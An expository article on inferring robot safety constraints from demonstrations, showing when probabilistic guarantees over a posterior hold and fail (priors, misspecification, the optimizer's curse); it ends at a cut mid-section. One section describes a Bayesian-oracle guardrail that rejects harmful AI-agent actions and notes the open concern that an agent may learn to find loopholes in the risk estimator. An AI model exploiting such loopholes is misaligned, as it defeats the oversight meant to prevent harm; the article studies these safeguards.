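# When the posterior is wrong: how probabilistic safety guarantees over inferred constraints fail

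## Inferring a safety constraint and planning with the uncertainty that remains

Constraint inference is a field of robotics and machine learning in which an algorithm, the learner, infers unstated safety rules from recordings of people or machines that already follow them. A constraint is a rule that a plan must not break, and it can apply to states (a robot's position or speed, for example), actions or whole trajectories. Each recorded trajectory is called a demonstration, and the learner assumes that the demonstrator respects the constraint. Demonstrations seldom settle exactly what the constraint is, so some methods keep a probability distribution over the candidates. They allow a robot only those plans whose probability of breaking the constraint, computed from that distribution, stays below a limit such as 1%. The limit therefore applies to risk as the learner estimates it, and it holds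 for real behaviour only if the learner's distribution is right.

### Why constraints come from demonstrations

Engineers often can't write down a safety rule because nobody knows it in a form that a machine could use. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of cars merging on a highway. Drivers can leave a short gap between cars in good weather when traffic is slow and dense, but they need a longer one in bad weather when traffic is fast and sparse. Few experienced drivers could state this rule as a formula, but they follow it, so recordings of their driving reflect it.

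A robot could instead learn by trial and error. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024) point out in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an agent which starts from nothing must learn safety constraints through experience, which in the real world can include the accident those constraints are meant to prevent. Copying the expert's movements outright avoids this, but it limits the robot to tasks for which somebody has recorded expert trajectories. A learner that has separated the constraint from the task can apply it to a new task.

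A learned constraint also transfers to new environments better than a learned penalty does. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the shortest route to a goal earns a reward of 10 and passes through a certain state, while a detour around that state earns 9. The demonstrators always take the detour. A learner can explain this by forbidding the state or by penalizing entry by slightly more than 1, say 1.2, and both explanations reproduce the behaviour. If the detour earns only 8.6 in a new environment, the shortest route is worth more, at 8.8 after the penalty. An agent with the learned penalty therefore enters the state that the demonstrators avoided, while an agent with the learned constraint still takes the detour.

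### Many constraints fit the same demonstrations

Demonstrations usually have more than one explanation. Liu and colleagues draw a small grid in which the demonstrators make a detour between start and goal. A forbidden middle row accounts for the detour, since otherwise the demonstrators would have gone through it. The top and bottom rows may also be forbidden, but the demonstrators had little reason to go there, so their path looks much the same either way. More demonstrations of the same task do little to show whether those rows are forbidden.

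Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020) explain in *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* that a cautious planner can rarely respect every constraint the demonstrations leave possible, because these constraints often form an infinite set so large that no plan satisfies all of them. They argue that, for an arm in a cluttered home, no trajectory can be guaranteed safe unless the demonstrations have come up against each of the many obstacles.

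Most of the field has instead picked one candidate constraint set. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the usual rule, which is to assume that the demonstrators' reward is known and then look for the smallest constraint set that best explains their behaviour. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) describes the aim similarly. Choosing the smallest set is a reasonable way to break ties when explaining behaviour, but it is awkward for safety because it permits whatever the demonstrations leave unresolved.

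With a distribution over candidate constraints, a planner can route the robot through a region that is probably free and around one that is probably forbidden. The distribution also shows where another demonstration would reduce the uncertainty most. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives both reasons for keeping a distribution over rewards, and they apply to constraints too.

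### From the prior to the chance constraint

Write $\theta$ for a candidate constraint and $D$ for the demonstrations. The hypothesis class $\Theta$ is the set of constraints that the learner can represent and therefore consider. The prior $p(\theta)$ is the probability distribution over that class before the demonstrations come in. The likelihood $p(D \mid \theta)$ is the probability of these demonstrations if $\theta$ were the true constraint. To write it down, the designer has to assume something about how demonstrators behave, so the likelihood is also the demonstrator model. Bayes' rule turns these ingredients into the posterior, the distribution over the class that takes the demonstrations into account:

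$$p(\theta \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)}{\int_\Theta p(D \mid \theta')\,p(\theta')\,d\theta'}$$

Any particular plan $\tau$ would break some members of the class and respect the others. The posterior mass of those it would break is its posterior violation probability. A chance constraint requires this probability to be at most a stated level $\varepsilon$, the nominal level:

$$\int_{\{\theta \in \Theta \,:\, \tau \text{ breaks } \theta\}} p(\theta \mid D)\,d\theta \;\le\; \varepsilon$$

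Chou and colleagues express the same condition as a requirement that the plan be safe with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. When the class has only a few members, the integral is a sum. For example, if three candidates have posterior probabilities of 0.900, 0.092 and 0.008, a plan that violates only the least probable candidate has a posterior violation probability of 0.8% and passes at a nominal level of 1%. A plan that violates the two least probable candidates has a posterior violation probability of 10% and fails.

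Engineers also use the term chance constraint when the rule is known but the robot's motion is uncertain. *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) addresses such a problem, and its failure level refers to planning problems drawn at random from some distribution. With an inferred constraint, the robot's motion may involve no randomness. If the constraint is a fixed wall, a given plan either hits it or does not, and the probability measures the learner's uncertainty about the wall.

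### A robot and a wall

The simplest case that shows all of this is a robot on a line. It starts at 0 and must not pass a wall at an unknown distance $\theta$ ahead. Earlier, $n$ demonstrators drove along the same line, and each stopped once. The learner assumes that their stopping points are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and $\theta$. Let $m$ be the farthest stopping point.

Under this demonstrator model, one stop has density $1/\theta$, and all $n$ together have density $\theta^{-n}$, as long as the wall lies at $m$ or beyond. A wall closer than $m$ has likelihood zero, because a demonstrator would have driven through it. For the prior, take a density proportional to $1/\theta$, which gives the same weight to a wall between 1 and 2 metres as to one between 2 and 4 or between 4 and 8. This prior has no finite total, but a single stop is enough to make the posterior a proper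 distribution. Multiplying likelihood and prior gives something proportional to $\theta^{-(n+1)}$ for $\theta \ge m$, and after normalisation the posterior density is

$$p(\theta \mid D) = \frac{n\,m^n}{\theta^{\,n+1}}, \qquad \theta \ge m.$$

A plan to drive to the point $x$ breaks the constraint if the wall lies before $x$. For $x \ge m$, the posterior violation probability is therefore

$$\int_m^x \frac{n\,m^n}{\theta^{\,n+1}}\,d\theta = 1 - \left(\frac{m}{x}\right)^n.$$

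Setting this equal to $\varepsilon$ and solving for $x$ gives the farthest point that the chance constraint permits:

$$x_{\max} = m\,(1-\varepsilon)^{-1/n}.$$

If the farthest demonstrator stopped at 10 metres and $\varepsilon$ is 1%, the robot may drive 2 centimetres past that stop when $n = 5$ and half a centimetre past it when $n = 20$.

More demonstrations leave the robot less room beyond $m$, because the posterior concentrates just above it. If twenty stops all fall short of 10 metres, for example, the wall is unlikely to be much farther away. But $m$ itself tends to grow as demonstrations accumulate, so the robot still gets closer to the wall. If the wall is at 12 metres, the farthest of five uniformly distributed stops lies at 10 metres on average, and the farthest of twenty at about 11.4.

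In this example, a single estimate of the wall's position, even a defensible one, would not be enough to work out how far the robot can go at a risk of 1%. With five stops, the posterior mean puts the wall at 12.5 metres. A planner that treated this figure as the truth could drive the robot up to 12.5 metres, where the posterior violation probability is 67%. The maximum-likelihood estimate, the wall position that makes the observed stops most probable, is $m$ itself, so a robot that respected it would never go past 10 metres.

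### From single estimates to posteriors

Early methods could identify which constraints were compatible with the demonstrations, but had no principled way to rank them. Scobee and Sastry (2019) provided one in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that the probability of a demonstrator picking a trajectory grows exponentially with its reward. Forbidding some trajectories makes the remaining ones more probable, so the best constraint is the one that removes the most probability without ruling out anything a demonstrator did. Without further limits, this criterion would forbid everything outside the demonstrations. Scobee and Sastry therefore restrict the candidates to single states, actions and features, add them one at a time, and stop when the next addition improves the fit too little. On a 9-by-9 grid with 100 simulated demonstrations,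 the recovered constraints agreed with the true ones, but the method missed some. One was a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, which hardly any agent heading for the bottom-right corner would do even if allowed. In recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle, the method detected the obstacle but missed some of its cells and added three spurious ones. Malik, Anwar and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, extended the same formulation to continuous spaces with a neural network, but still produced a single estimate. Scobee and Sastry use Bayes' rule with a uniform prior, but only to find the peak of the posterior, so their estimate treats the missed diagonal move as allowed.

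*Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown, 2022) criticized prior work for considering only a point estimate, although Chou and colleagues had planned with a belief over box-shaped constraints two years earlier. The paper proposed Bayesian inverse constraint reinforcement learning, which infers a posterior from demonstrated trajectories, including partial and suboptimal ones. *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024) added preferences as evidence. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025) uses a Gaussian-process posterior, a distribution over smooth constraint functions, to choose the start and goal of the next demonstration so that it falls where the uncertainty is greatest.

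Few methods so far infer a posterior over constraints. Most of the 18 entries in Liu and colleagues' table of methods return a single constraint, and their chapter on posterior distributions covers three approaches. One of these, Bayesian inverse constraint reinforcement learning, has so far worked mainly in discrete state spaces, and they list extending it to continuous ones as an open problem. They also note that most tests take place in simulation and that the theory of when demonstrations identify a constraint is still at an early stage. Two years later, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, divide the field into two camps. Inverse optimal control learns a lot from few demonstrations, but typically needs known dynamics and a constraint of known form. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning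 needs neither, but has few theoretical guarantees that the constraint it recovers is accurate. Their own method combines the two, and it too learns a single constraint, represented by one neural network.

### What the posterior depends on

The figure of 10.020 metres in the wall example depends on four inputs: the hypothesis class, the demonstrator model, the prior and the computation. The hypothesis class contains only single fixed walls, so it cannot represent a second obstacle in front of the wall that every demonstrator happened to steer around. The demonstrator model assumes that people are equally likely to stop anywhere up to the wall, although real drivers might keep their distance. The prior is $1/\theta$, and a designer with firm views about the building would choose another. Anyone can do the integral in this example by hand, but Chou and colleagues needed 30 parameters to describe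 five uncertain obstacles around a quadrotor. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual form of inverse constrained reinforcement learning as three nested optimisation problems. At that size the learner generally has to approximate the posterior. An error in any of the four inputs can move the farthest permitted point, and the learner will still compute a violation probability of 1% there.

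## What a bound on posterior violation probability guarantees

Even if the hypothesis class, demonstrator model, prior and computation are all correct, "at most a 1% chance of violation" can mean three different things, and the chance constraint does not guarantee all of them.

### Three meanings of 1%

Suppose a company sends robots into many buildings, each with a wall at a different distance. The prior-average guarantee is that at most 1% of accepted plans across all the buildings hit a wall, provided the distances vary as the prior describes and the demonstrators stop as the likelihood describes.

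The owner of one building wants a different guarantee, because her wall stays where it is and only the demonstrations could have varied. Another five drivers would have stopped at other points, and the robot would have inferred a different limit. The fixed-constraint guarantee is that at most 1% of accepted plans hit the wall over repeated sets of demonstrations in the same building, wherever that wall is.

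The third meaning concerns a single robot about to set off, with one wall, one set of demonstrations and one plan. Nothing repeats, so the 1% is a degree of belief about the wall, and it is right only for someone who accepts the prior and the likelihood.

The fixed-constraint guarantee is stronger than the prior-average one. *Calibrating Bayesian Inference* (Liu, Williams and Hannig, 2025) makes the general argument that if the error rate is at most 1% for every possible truth, it is also at most 1% for any mixture of truths. The reverse does not hold, because the average can be low even when the error rate for a rare constraint is high.

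### Why the bound holds on average

The prior-average guarantee follows from writing the same joint distribution in two ways. One can first pick a constraint from the prior and then demonstrations from the likelihood, or first pick demonstrations from their overall distribution $p(D)$ and then a constraint from the posterior. Both orders give the same probability to every pair of constraint and data set:

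$$p(\theta)\,p(D \mid \theta) = p(D)\,p(\theta \mid D).$$

Let $\tau(D)$ be the plan that the planner picks after seeing $D$. Using the second order, the probability that this plan breaks the constraint is

$$\Pr\big(\tau(D) \text{ breaks } \theta\big) = \int p(D)\left[\int_{\{\theta \,:\, \tau(D) \text{ breaks } \theta\}} p(\theta \mid D)\,d\theta\right] dD \;\le\; \int p(D)\,\varepsilon\,dD = \varepsilon.$$

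The expression in square brackets is the posterior violation probability of the chosen plan. The chance constraint keeps it at or below $\varepsilon$ for every data set, so its average over data sets is also at most $\varepsilon$. If no plan satisfies the constraint for some data sets, the robot stays put, and the same argument applied to the remaining data sets shows that the violation rate among accepted plans is at most $\varepsilon$.

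The planner can use the data in any way. It may search through a million candidate plans and take one that barely passes, because both $D$ and the plan are fixed inside the brackets. The only condition is that the planner has no information about the constraint beyond what the posterior already takes into account. Liu, Williams and Hannig prove a closely related result with the same exchange of integrals, and they also let the analyst choose hypotheses after seeing the data.

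### One constraint can fail every time

Now suppose that 999 buildings in 1,000 have a wall at 12 metres and the remaining one has a wall at 6 metres. The learner's prior matches these proportions. Three demonstrators stop at uniformly distributed points before the wall, and the robot's goal is at 11 metres.

In the building with the near wall, all three demonstrators stop short of 6 metres. Each stop is twice as probable with a wall at 6 metres as with one at 12, so three stops are eight times as probable. The posterior probability of the near wall is therefore 8/(8 + 999), or 0.79%. This is below the 1% limit, so the learner accepts the plan and the robot hits the wall. The same happens for every possible set of three demonstrations in that building, so the actual violation rate there is 100%. The plan is always safe in the other buildings, and the violation rate averaged over all the buildings,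 including this one, is 0.1%, which is within the limit. A fourth demonstrator would raise the posterior probability of the near wall to 1.6%, and the learner would reject the plan.

The inference in this example is sound, but an average over other people's buildings is of no use to the owner of the unusual one. *The E-Posterior* (2023) makes the same distinction. It argues that Bayesian assessments are appropriate for every decision problem at once if the prior truly represents beliefs, but that guarantees that hold under each possible parameter value need a different construction.

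### Exact coverage in the wall example

The original wall example, with its continuous range of walls and its $1/\theta$ prior, does meet the fixed-constraint guarantee. Fix the true wall at $\theta^*$ and let the robot drive all the way to its limit, $x_{\max} = m(1-\varepsilon)^{-1/n}$. It passes the wall exactly when

$$m > \theta^*(1-\varepsilon)^{1/n}.$$

Each of the $n$ demonstrators stops before a point $t$ with probability $t/\theta^*$, so all of them do with probability $(t/\theta^*)^n$. Putting in $t = \theta^*(1-\varepsilon)^{1/n}$ gives

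$$\Pr(x_{\max} > \theta^*) = 1 - \left(\frac{\theta^*(1-\varepsilon)^{1/n}}{\theta^*}\right)^{n} = 1-(1-\varepsilon) = \varepsilon.$$

The wall's position cancels out, so the actual violation rate equals the nominal level for every wall and any number of demonstrators. With a wall at 12 metres and five demonstrators, the robot goes too far only if somebody stopped within 2.4 centimetres of the wall. With twenty demonstrators, that distance is 6 millimetres. In both cases, the probability that somebody stopped that close is 1%.

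This exactness comes from a symmetry. The ratio $m/\theta^*$ has the same distribution whether the wall is 2 or 200 metres away, and the $1/\theta$ prior also treats all scales alike. If the designer instead chooses a prior that is flat in $\theta$, which gives more weight to distant walls, the same steps give an actual rate of $1-(1-\varepsilon)^{n/(n-1)}$. At a nominal 1%, that is 1.25% with five demonstrators and 1.99% with two. These errors are small, but they come from changing only the prior in a problem with one unknown number. A constraint of several obstacles, with demonstrators whose routes depend on the layout, generally has no such symmetry.

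The $1/\theta$ prior does not integrate to a finite value, so no real collection of buildings can follow it, and the proof that averages over the prior does not apply directly. That proof isn't needed here, because the rate is $\varepsilon$ for each wall and therefore for any mixture of walls.

### From the average to the true constraint

Without such a symmetry, a small enough $\varepsilon$ still gives a guarantee for the true constraint $\theta^*$. Suppose the hypothesis class is countable, meaning its members can be listed one by one, and let $\pi$ be the prior probability of $\theta^*$. The true constraint contributes $\pi$ times its own violation rate to the prior average, which is at most $\varepsilon$, so its own rate is at most $\varepsilon/\pi$. For the building with the near wall, this bound is 1% divided by 0.1%, or 10, which is uninformative because a violation rate can never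 exceed 1.

A second argument leads to the same number and shows where it comes from. By Bayes' rule, the inverse of the true constraint's posterior probability is

$$\frac{1}{p(\theta^* \mid D)} = \frac{p(D)}{\pi\,p(D \mid \theta^*)}.$$

If the demonstrations really come from $p(D \mid \theta^*)$, the average of this quantity over data sets is

$$\sum_D p(D \mid \theta^*)\,\frac{p(D)}{\pi\,p(D \mid \theta^*)} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\pi},$$

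because the likelihood cancels and the probabilities $p(D)$ add up to at most 1. Markov's inequality states that a non-negative quantity reaches $k$ times its mean with probability at most $1/k$. Taking $k = 1/\delta$, the inverse reaches $1/(\delta\pi)$ with probability at most $\delta$. In other words, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$p(\theta^* \mid D) > \delta\pi.$$

If a plan breaks the true constraint, its posterior violation probability is at least the posterior mass of that constraint. So if the learner accepts only plans whose posterior violation probability is below $\delta\pi$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, no plan it could accept breaks the true constraint.

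With 100 equally likely candidates, $\pi$ is 1%. An engineer who wants to be 95% sure sets $\delta = 5\%$ and needs $\varepsilon$ below 0.05%, which is twenty times stricter than the usual 1%. A limit of 1% corresponds to $\delta = 100\%$, so it gives no guarantee about any particular candidate.

How small $\varepsilon$ must be depends on how finely the designer divides the class. If the wall could stand at any of 1,000 equally likely positions instead of 100, $\varepsilon$ would have to be ten times smaller, even though the robot and the building are the same. With a continuous range of positions, each one has prior probability zero and the argument gives no guarantee. The exact coverage in the wall example shows that such a small $\varepsilon$ is sometimes unnecessary.

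Robots often replan as new demonstrations arrive, and the true constraint's posterior mass could fall too low after any of these updates. Ville's inequality covers all the updates at once. It extends Markov's inequality to a sequence of non-negative quantities whose expected next value, given the past, is never more than the present one. The inverse of the true constraint's posterior probability is such a sequence, by the same cancellation applied to one new observation at a time. The probability that the true constraint's posterior mass ever falls below $\delta\pi$ is therefore still at most $\delta$.

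### The same bound as a guardrail for AI agents

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, use this result to design a guardrail that rejects an AI agent's action if it is too likely to do harm. Their hypotheses, which they call theories, are complete probabilistic models of the world, and each gives every action a probability of harm. They show that the floor of $\delta\pi$ cannot be raised in general, using an example with two theories. The first observation is certain to be a 1 under the false theory and has probability $\delta$ of being a 1 under the true one. After that, both theories make the same predictions. If the first observation is a 1, the true theory's probability drops to roughly $\delta$ times its prior, and later observations do not change it. With a prior of 1% and $\delta = 5\%$, it stays at 0.0505%.

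Their guardrail collects the theories that are still credible and rejects an action if the estimated harm under any of them exceeds a threshold, rather than averaging harm over the posterior. A theory is credible if it holds at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined posterior mass of itself and all the theories ranked above it. If $\alpha$ is below $\delta\pi$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true theory stays in this set at all times, so the highest harm estimate in the set is at least the true one.

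For constraints, this means checking the probability of the most probable candidate that a plan breaks, whereas a chance constraint limits the total probability of all the candidates the plan breaks. With 100 candidates again, and a floor of 0.05%, a plan that breaks 30 candidates with a posterior probability of 0.04% each has a posterior violation probability of 1.2% and fails the 1% limit. Yet it is safe with 95% confidence, because the true constraint very probably has a higher posterior probability than any of those 30. A plan that breaks a single candidate with a probability of 0.8% passes the 1% limit, but that candidate could easily be the true constraint.

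Bengio and colleagues compared such guardrails in simulation. An agent repeatedly chose among ten actions with unknown average rewards, and any reward above a threshold counted as an explosion and ended the episode. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determined the rewards, giving 1,024 equally likely candidates, so at $\delta = 5\%$ the guarantee requires $\alpha$ below 0.005%. Over 10,000 episodes of up to 25 steps, guardrails with $\alpha$ close to zero rejected almost every action, which led to few explosions but little reward. A guardrail that averaged harm over the posterior, the counterpart of a chance constraint, had no explosions at strict thresholds and many at loose ones. Even a guardrail that used the true theory had frequent explosions when it allowed a 10% risk per step, since 25 steps at that risk give a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

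The simulation drew the hidden list from the agent's own prior, and the agent updated its beliefs with the right likelihood. The results therefore show what the agent loses by being cautious when its assumptions are correct, but provide little evidence about what happens when they are wrong. They still matter for planning because, with large $\alpha$, the guardrail overestimated harm for most actions but usually underestimated it for actions whose true probability of harm was 50%.

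More data can make strict limits unnecessary. Bengio and colleagues also prove that the posterior eventually concentrates on the truth if observations are independent and identically distributed, all theories make different predictions and the truth has positive prior probability. Once the true constraint's posterior mass exceeds $\varepsilon$, no plan that breaks it can satisfy the bound. But the result doesn't give the number of observations this takes, and different constraints often make the same predictions. If two constraints make the demonstrations equally probable, as in the grids where the top and bottom rows may or may not be forbidden, their relative odds stay the same as in the prior.

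### Where the proof stops working

The floor $\delta\pi$ is zero if $\pi$ is zero, which happens when the hypothesis class leaves out the true constraint or the prior rules it out. More data need not help in that case. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and a learner who considers only two coins, biased by equal amounts towards heads and tails. The posterior keeps swinging between near-certainty in one bias and near-certainty in the other. If the two candidate coins show heads 60% and 40% of the time, 55 heads in 100 tosses give a posterior probability of 98% that the coin favours heads. A fair coin often lands this far from an even split, because the number of heads in 100 tosses has a standard deviation of 5.

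The likelihood cancels only if the demonstrations come from the distribution that the learner assumes. If they come from some other distribution $g(D)$, the average of the inverse posterior probability becomes

$$\sum_D g(D)\,\frac{p(D)}{\pi\,p(D \mid \theta^*)},$$

and this can be arbitrarily large. It grows when real demonstrators often do things that the demonstrator model considers nearly impossible under the true constraint. The posterior mass of the truth can then fall far below $\delta\pi$, even though the prior gave it a fair chance.

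The proof also assumes the planner checks plans against the exact posterior. An approximate posterior may put less probability on the constraints that a plan breaks. A bound on the total-variation distance between the two posteriors limits the size of this underestimate. That distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Bengio and colleagues list approximation error among their open problems and ask how to be sure that an agent has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator.

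The prior-average guarantee fails for the same reasons. Liu, Williams and Hannig show that when the true distribution of parameters differs from the prior, the inner integral of the proof gains an extra factor, the ratio of the correct posterior to the learner's. If the correct posterior puts ten times as much mass as the learner's on the constraints that a plan breaks, a computed violation probability of 1% should be 10%. For the case of a single fixed truth, they cite the false confidence theorem, under which some false hypothesis will often receive high posterior probability.

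### How planning magnifies errors

A planner searches for plans that score well on its objective and meet the limit on posterior violation probability. If the posterior is wrong, the plans that meet the limit include those whose risk the learner has underestimated.

Suppose that a robot has a slow, safe route and 100 possible shortcuts, and that each shortcut has a 10% risk of breaking the constraint under the correct posterior. The learner's estimate for each shortcut is 10% multiplied by an independent random factor whose natural logarithm is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Half of the estimates are too high and half too low, and their average is about 16%, so the learner is not optimistic overall. To pass a 1% limit, an estimate must be too low by a factor of ten. This has probability

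$$\Phi(-\ln 10) = \Phi(-2.303) \approx 1.07\%,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The probability that at least one of the 100 shortcuts passes is then

$$1-(1-0.0107)^{100} \approx 66\%.$$

In two cases out of three, the robot finds a shortcut that it rates at 1% risk or less but whose actual risk is 10%. Its overall violation rate is 6.6%. With ten shortcuts to choose from, it would find one that passes about 10% of the time, and with 1,000 it would almost certainly find one. So a more thorough planner makes the robot less safe, even though its risk estimates are no worse.

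Decision analysts know this effect from cases where they choose the option with the highest estimated value. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that the chosen option should be expected to fall short of its estimate even if every estimate is unbiased, because an option is more likely to be chosen when its estimate is too high. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces their figures for equally good options whose estimates have independent, normally distributed errors. The average disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations with three options and 1.54 with ten. It shrinks when the options' true values differ, but more slowly than the original paper reported. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) raised the figure for three options spaced one standard deviation apart from 0.22 to 0.54.

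For ordinary choices, the error may affect only the forecast. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post with the same title as the paper, stresses that the optimizer isn't necessarily making bad decisions, only overestimating how well they will turn out. A safety limit is different because the estimate determines whether the robot may go ahead. In the shortcut example, a correct estimate would have kept the robot on the safe route.

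Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy that puts a prior on the true values and ranks the options by their posterior means. With a correct prior and likelihood, this removes the expected disappointment, for the same reason that the prior-average proof allows any choice of plan. Ben-Haim objects that somebody has to supply those distributions. A constraint learner already computes its violation probability from a posterior, so this remedy offers it no further correction. The search for a plan does no harm if that posterior is correct, but the remedy fails if it is wrong.

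The shortcut example exaggerates how independent the errors are. Violation probabilities computed from one posterior share some of their error, which weakens the effect of selection. Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two equally good options, each as likely to be rated too high as too low. If the errors are independent, at least one option looks too good 75% of the time, but if they move together, this falls to 50% and the average disappointment disappears. Likewise, if all 100 shortcuts shared a single random factor, the robot would accept a shortcut in only 1.07% of cases instead of 66%. In those cases, however, every shortcut would pass, and the robot could not use the estimates to pick out a safer one.

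Shared errors also persist, because the learner uses the same posterior until new demonstrations arrive, and if the model is wrong, new demonstrations may not correct it. If the errors were independent on each trip, the learner would be too cautious on some trips and too bold on others, and over a hundred trips the effects would partly cancel. Posterior probabilities add up to 1, so a posterior that underweights some constraints must overweight others. The learner then underestimates the risk of plans that break the underweighted constraints and overestimates the risk of plans that break the overweighted ones. A planner that searches for efficient routes therefore tends to choose plans from the first group on trip after trip. Tests of the violation rate have to include the planner, because plans picked at random could pass at close to the nominal level while the plans the robot uses do not.

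## When the true constraint lies outside the hypothesis class

A learner can give posterior probability only to constraints it can represent. If the true constraint isn't one of them, demonstrations still shift probability between the candidates, and the total is still 1. The learner therefore keeps computing violation probabilities, but they measure the risk of breaking constraints that are all false.

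### The nearest wrong constraint

Suppose a warehouse has two corridors, and the left one is closed to robots with heavy loads. The learner's records don't include loads, so its hypothesis class contains only the hypothesis that the left corridor is open to every robot and the hypothesis that it is closed to every robot. Half of the demonstrators carry heavy loads and always go right. The other half carry light loads and take either corridor with equal probability. The recording system logs the wrong corridor one time in ten.

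If the corridor were open to all, half of the recordings would show the left corridor. If it were closed to all, 10% would, because of logging errors. The actual share is 30%, halfway between the two. If 15 of 50 recordings show the left corridor and the two candidates started out equally probable, the posterior probability that it is closed is 2.7%. At a nominal level of 1%, the learner keeps a heavily loaded robot out. With the same proportion in 100 recordings, the posterior probability falls to 0.08% and the robot goes in. Real counts vary by chance, but the error becomes more likely with more data. The learner wrongly sends the heavy robot through 15% of the time after ten demonstrations, 62% of the time after 100 and about 98% of the time after 1,000.

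The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence explains which candidate wins. If $g$ is the true distribution of one observation, the divergence of a candidate $\theta$ from it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(g \,\|\, p_\theta) = \sum_x g(x)\,\log\frac{g(x)}{p(x \mid \theta)}.$$

It is zero if the candidate predicts the observations perfectly and grows as its predictions get worse. For independent observations, the law of large numbers gives the posterior odds between two candidates after $n$ of them:

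$$\log\frac{p(\theta_1 \mid D)}{p(\theta_2 \mid D)} \;\approx\; \log\frac{p(\theta_1)}{p(\theta_2)} + n\,\big[\mathrm{KL}(g\,\|\,p_{\theta_2}) - \mathrm{KL}(g\,\|\,p_{\theta_1})\big].$$

In the warehouse, the divergence is 0.082 for the open corridor and 0.154 for the closed one. The difference of 0.071 per recording adds up to 7.1 after 100 recordings. The learner therefore becomes certain of the open corridor, with odds of about 1,260 to 1, even though neither candidate is true.

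The divergence measures how well a candidate predicts the recordings, not how safe it is. A candidate can predict them well and still be wrong about the one robot that matters. If three quarters of the demonstrators carried heavy loads, the closed corridor would be the nearer candidate, and the learner would err on the side of caution. The same hypothesis class can therefore be safe or dangerous depending on who provided the demonstrations.

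Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, prove that the posterior concentrates near the members of the class with the smallest KL divergence from the truth, provided the prior gives enough weight to their neighbourhood and the class is not too complex. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, show by example that the usual condition on the prior is not sufficient by itself. A wrong model isn't always harmful. In the 2006 paper, a learner that fits a curve and wrongly assumes normally distributed errors still recovers the right curve. A wrong assumption matters for safety when it affects the boundary between allowed and forbidden.

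### The posterior also has the wrong width

For classes that vary smoothly with a few parameters, Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, also derive the shape of the posterior. Let $\bar\theta$ be the candidate nearest to the truth and $\hat\theta_n$ the maximum-likelihood estimate from $n$ independent observations. Let $V$ be the matrix of second derivatives of the KL divergence at $\bar\theta$, which measures how sharply the fit deteriorates away from it. Let $J$ be the covariance matrix of the score, the derivative of one observation's log-likelihood with respect to $\theta$. With many observations, the posterior is approximately a normal distribution centred on $\hat\theta_n$, with covariance

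$$\frac{1}{n}\,V^{-1},$$

while the estimate itself varies around $\bar\theta$ from one data set to the next with covariance

$$\frac{1}{n}\,V^{-1} J\, V^{-1}.$$

Statisticians call the second expression the sandwich covariance, because $J$ sits between two copies of $V^{-1}$. If the model is correct, $J$ equals $V$ and the two expressions agree, so a 99% credible interval contains the truth in about 99% of large data sets. If the model is wrong, the two expressions generally differ. *Bernstein - von Mises theorem and misspecified models* (2022) gives the sandwich covariance as the smallest that an unbiased estimator can achieve when the true model is unknown. A narrower posterior overstates how much we can learn from the data.

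The posterior can also be too wide. *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023) notes that credible sets can be overconfident or conservative, depending on the true distribution. In an example from Kleijn and van der Vaart's 2012 paper, the learner assumes normal observations with variance 1 when the true variance is $\sigma^2$. The coverage of its credible intervals can then range from nearly 0 to nearly 1.

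A missing feature can inflate the variance in this way. Suppose each demonstrator drives right up to a limit, and the recording locates that point with a normal error whose standard deviation is 10 centimetres. The learner assumes one limit for everybody, but the limit depends on the load and varies between demonstrators with a standard deviation of 17.3 centimetres. The recorded points therefore have a standard deviation of 20 centimetres instead of 10. With 25 demonstrations and a flat prior, the learner's posterior has a standard deviation of 2 centimetres, so it lets the robot drive to 4.7 centimetres short of the estimated limit, for a 1% risk of passing it. But the estimate's actual standard deviation is 4 centimetres, so the robot passes the average limit 12% of the time. More demonstrations don't reduce this figure, because the posterior and actual standard deviations shrink at the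 same rate.

Correcting the width would bring that figure back to 1%, but only for the average limit. In *Reliable Bayesian Inference in Misspecified Models*, Frazier, Kohn and colleagues (2023) call a credible set well calibrated if it contains the nearest candidate at the stated rate, whether or not it contains the truth at that rate. In the example, no robot carries the average load. If the loads of later robots vary like those of the demonstrators, robots exceed their own limits 40% of the time with the learner's width and 30% of the time with the correct one. As the number of demonstrations grows, both figures approach 50%, because half of the robots have a limit below the average.

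### A missing feature in the wall example

The theorem on the posterior's shape doesn't cover the wall example. It requires the log-likelihood to change gradually with the parameter, but moving the wall to just in front of a recorded stop makes that stop impossible. We can still work out the effect of a missing feature exactly.

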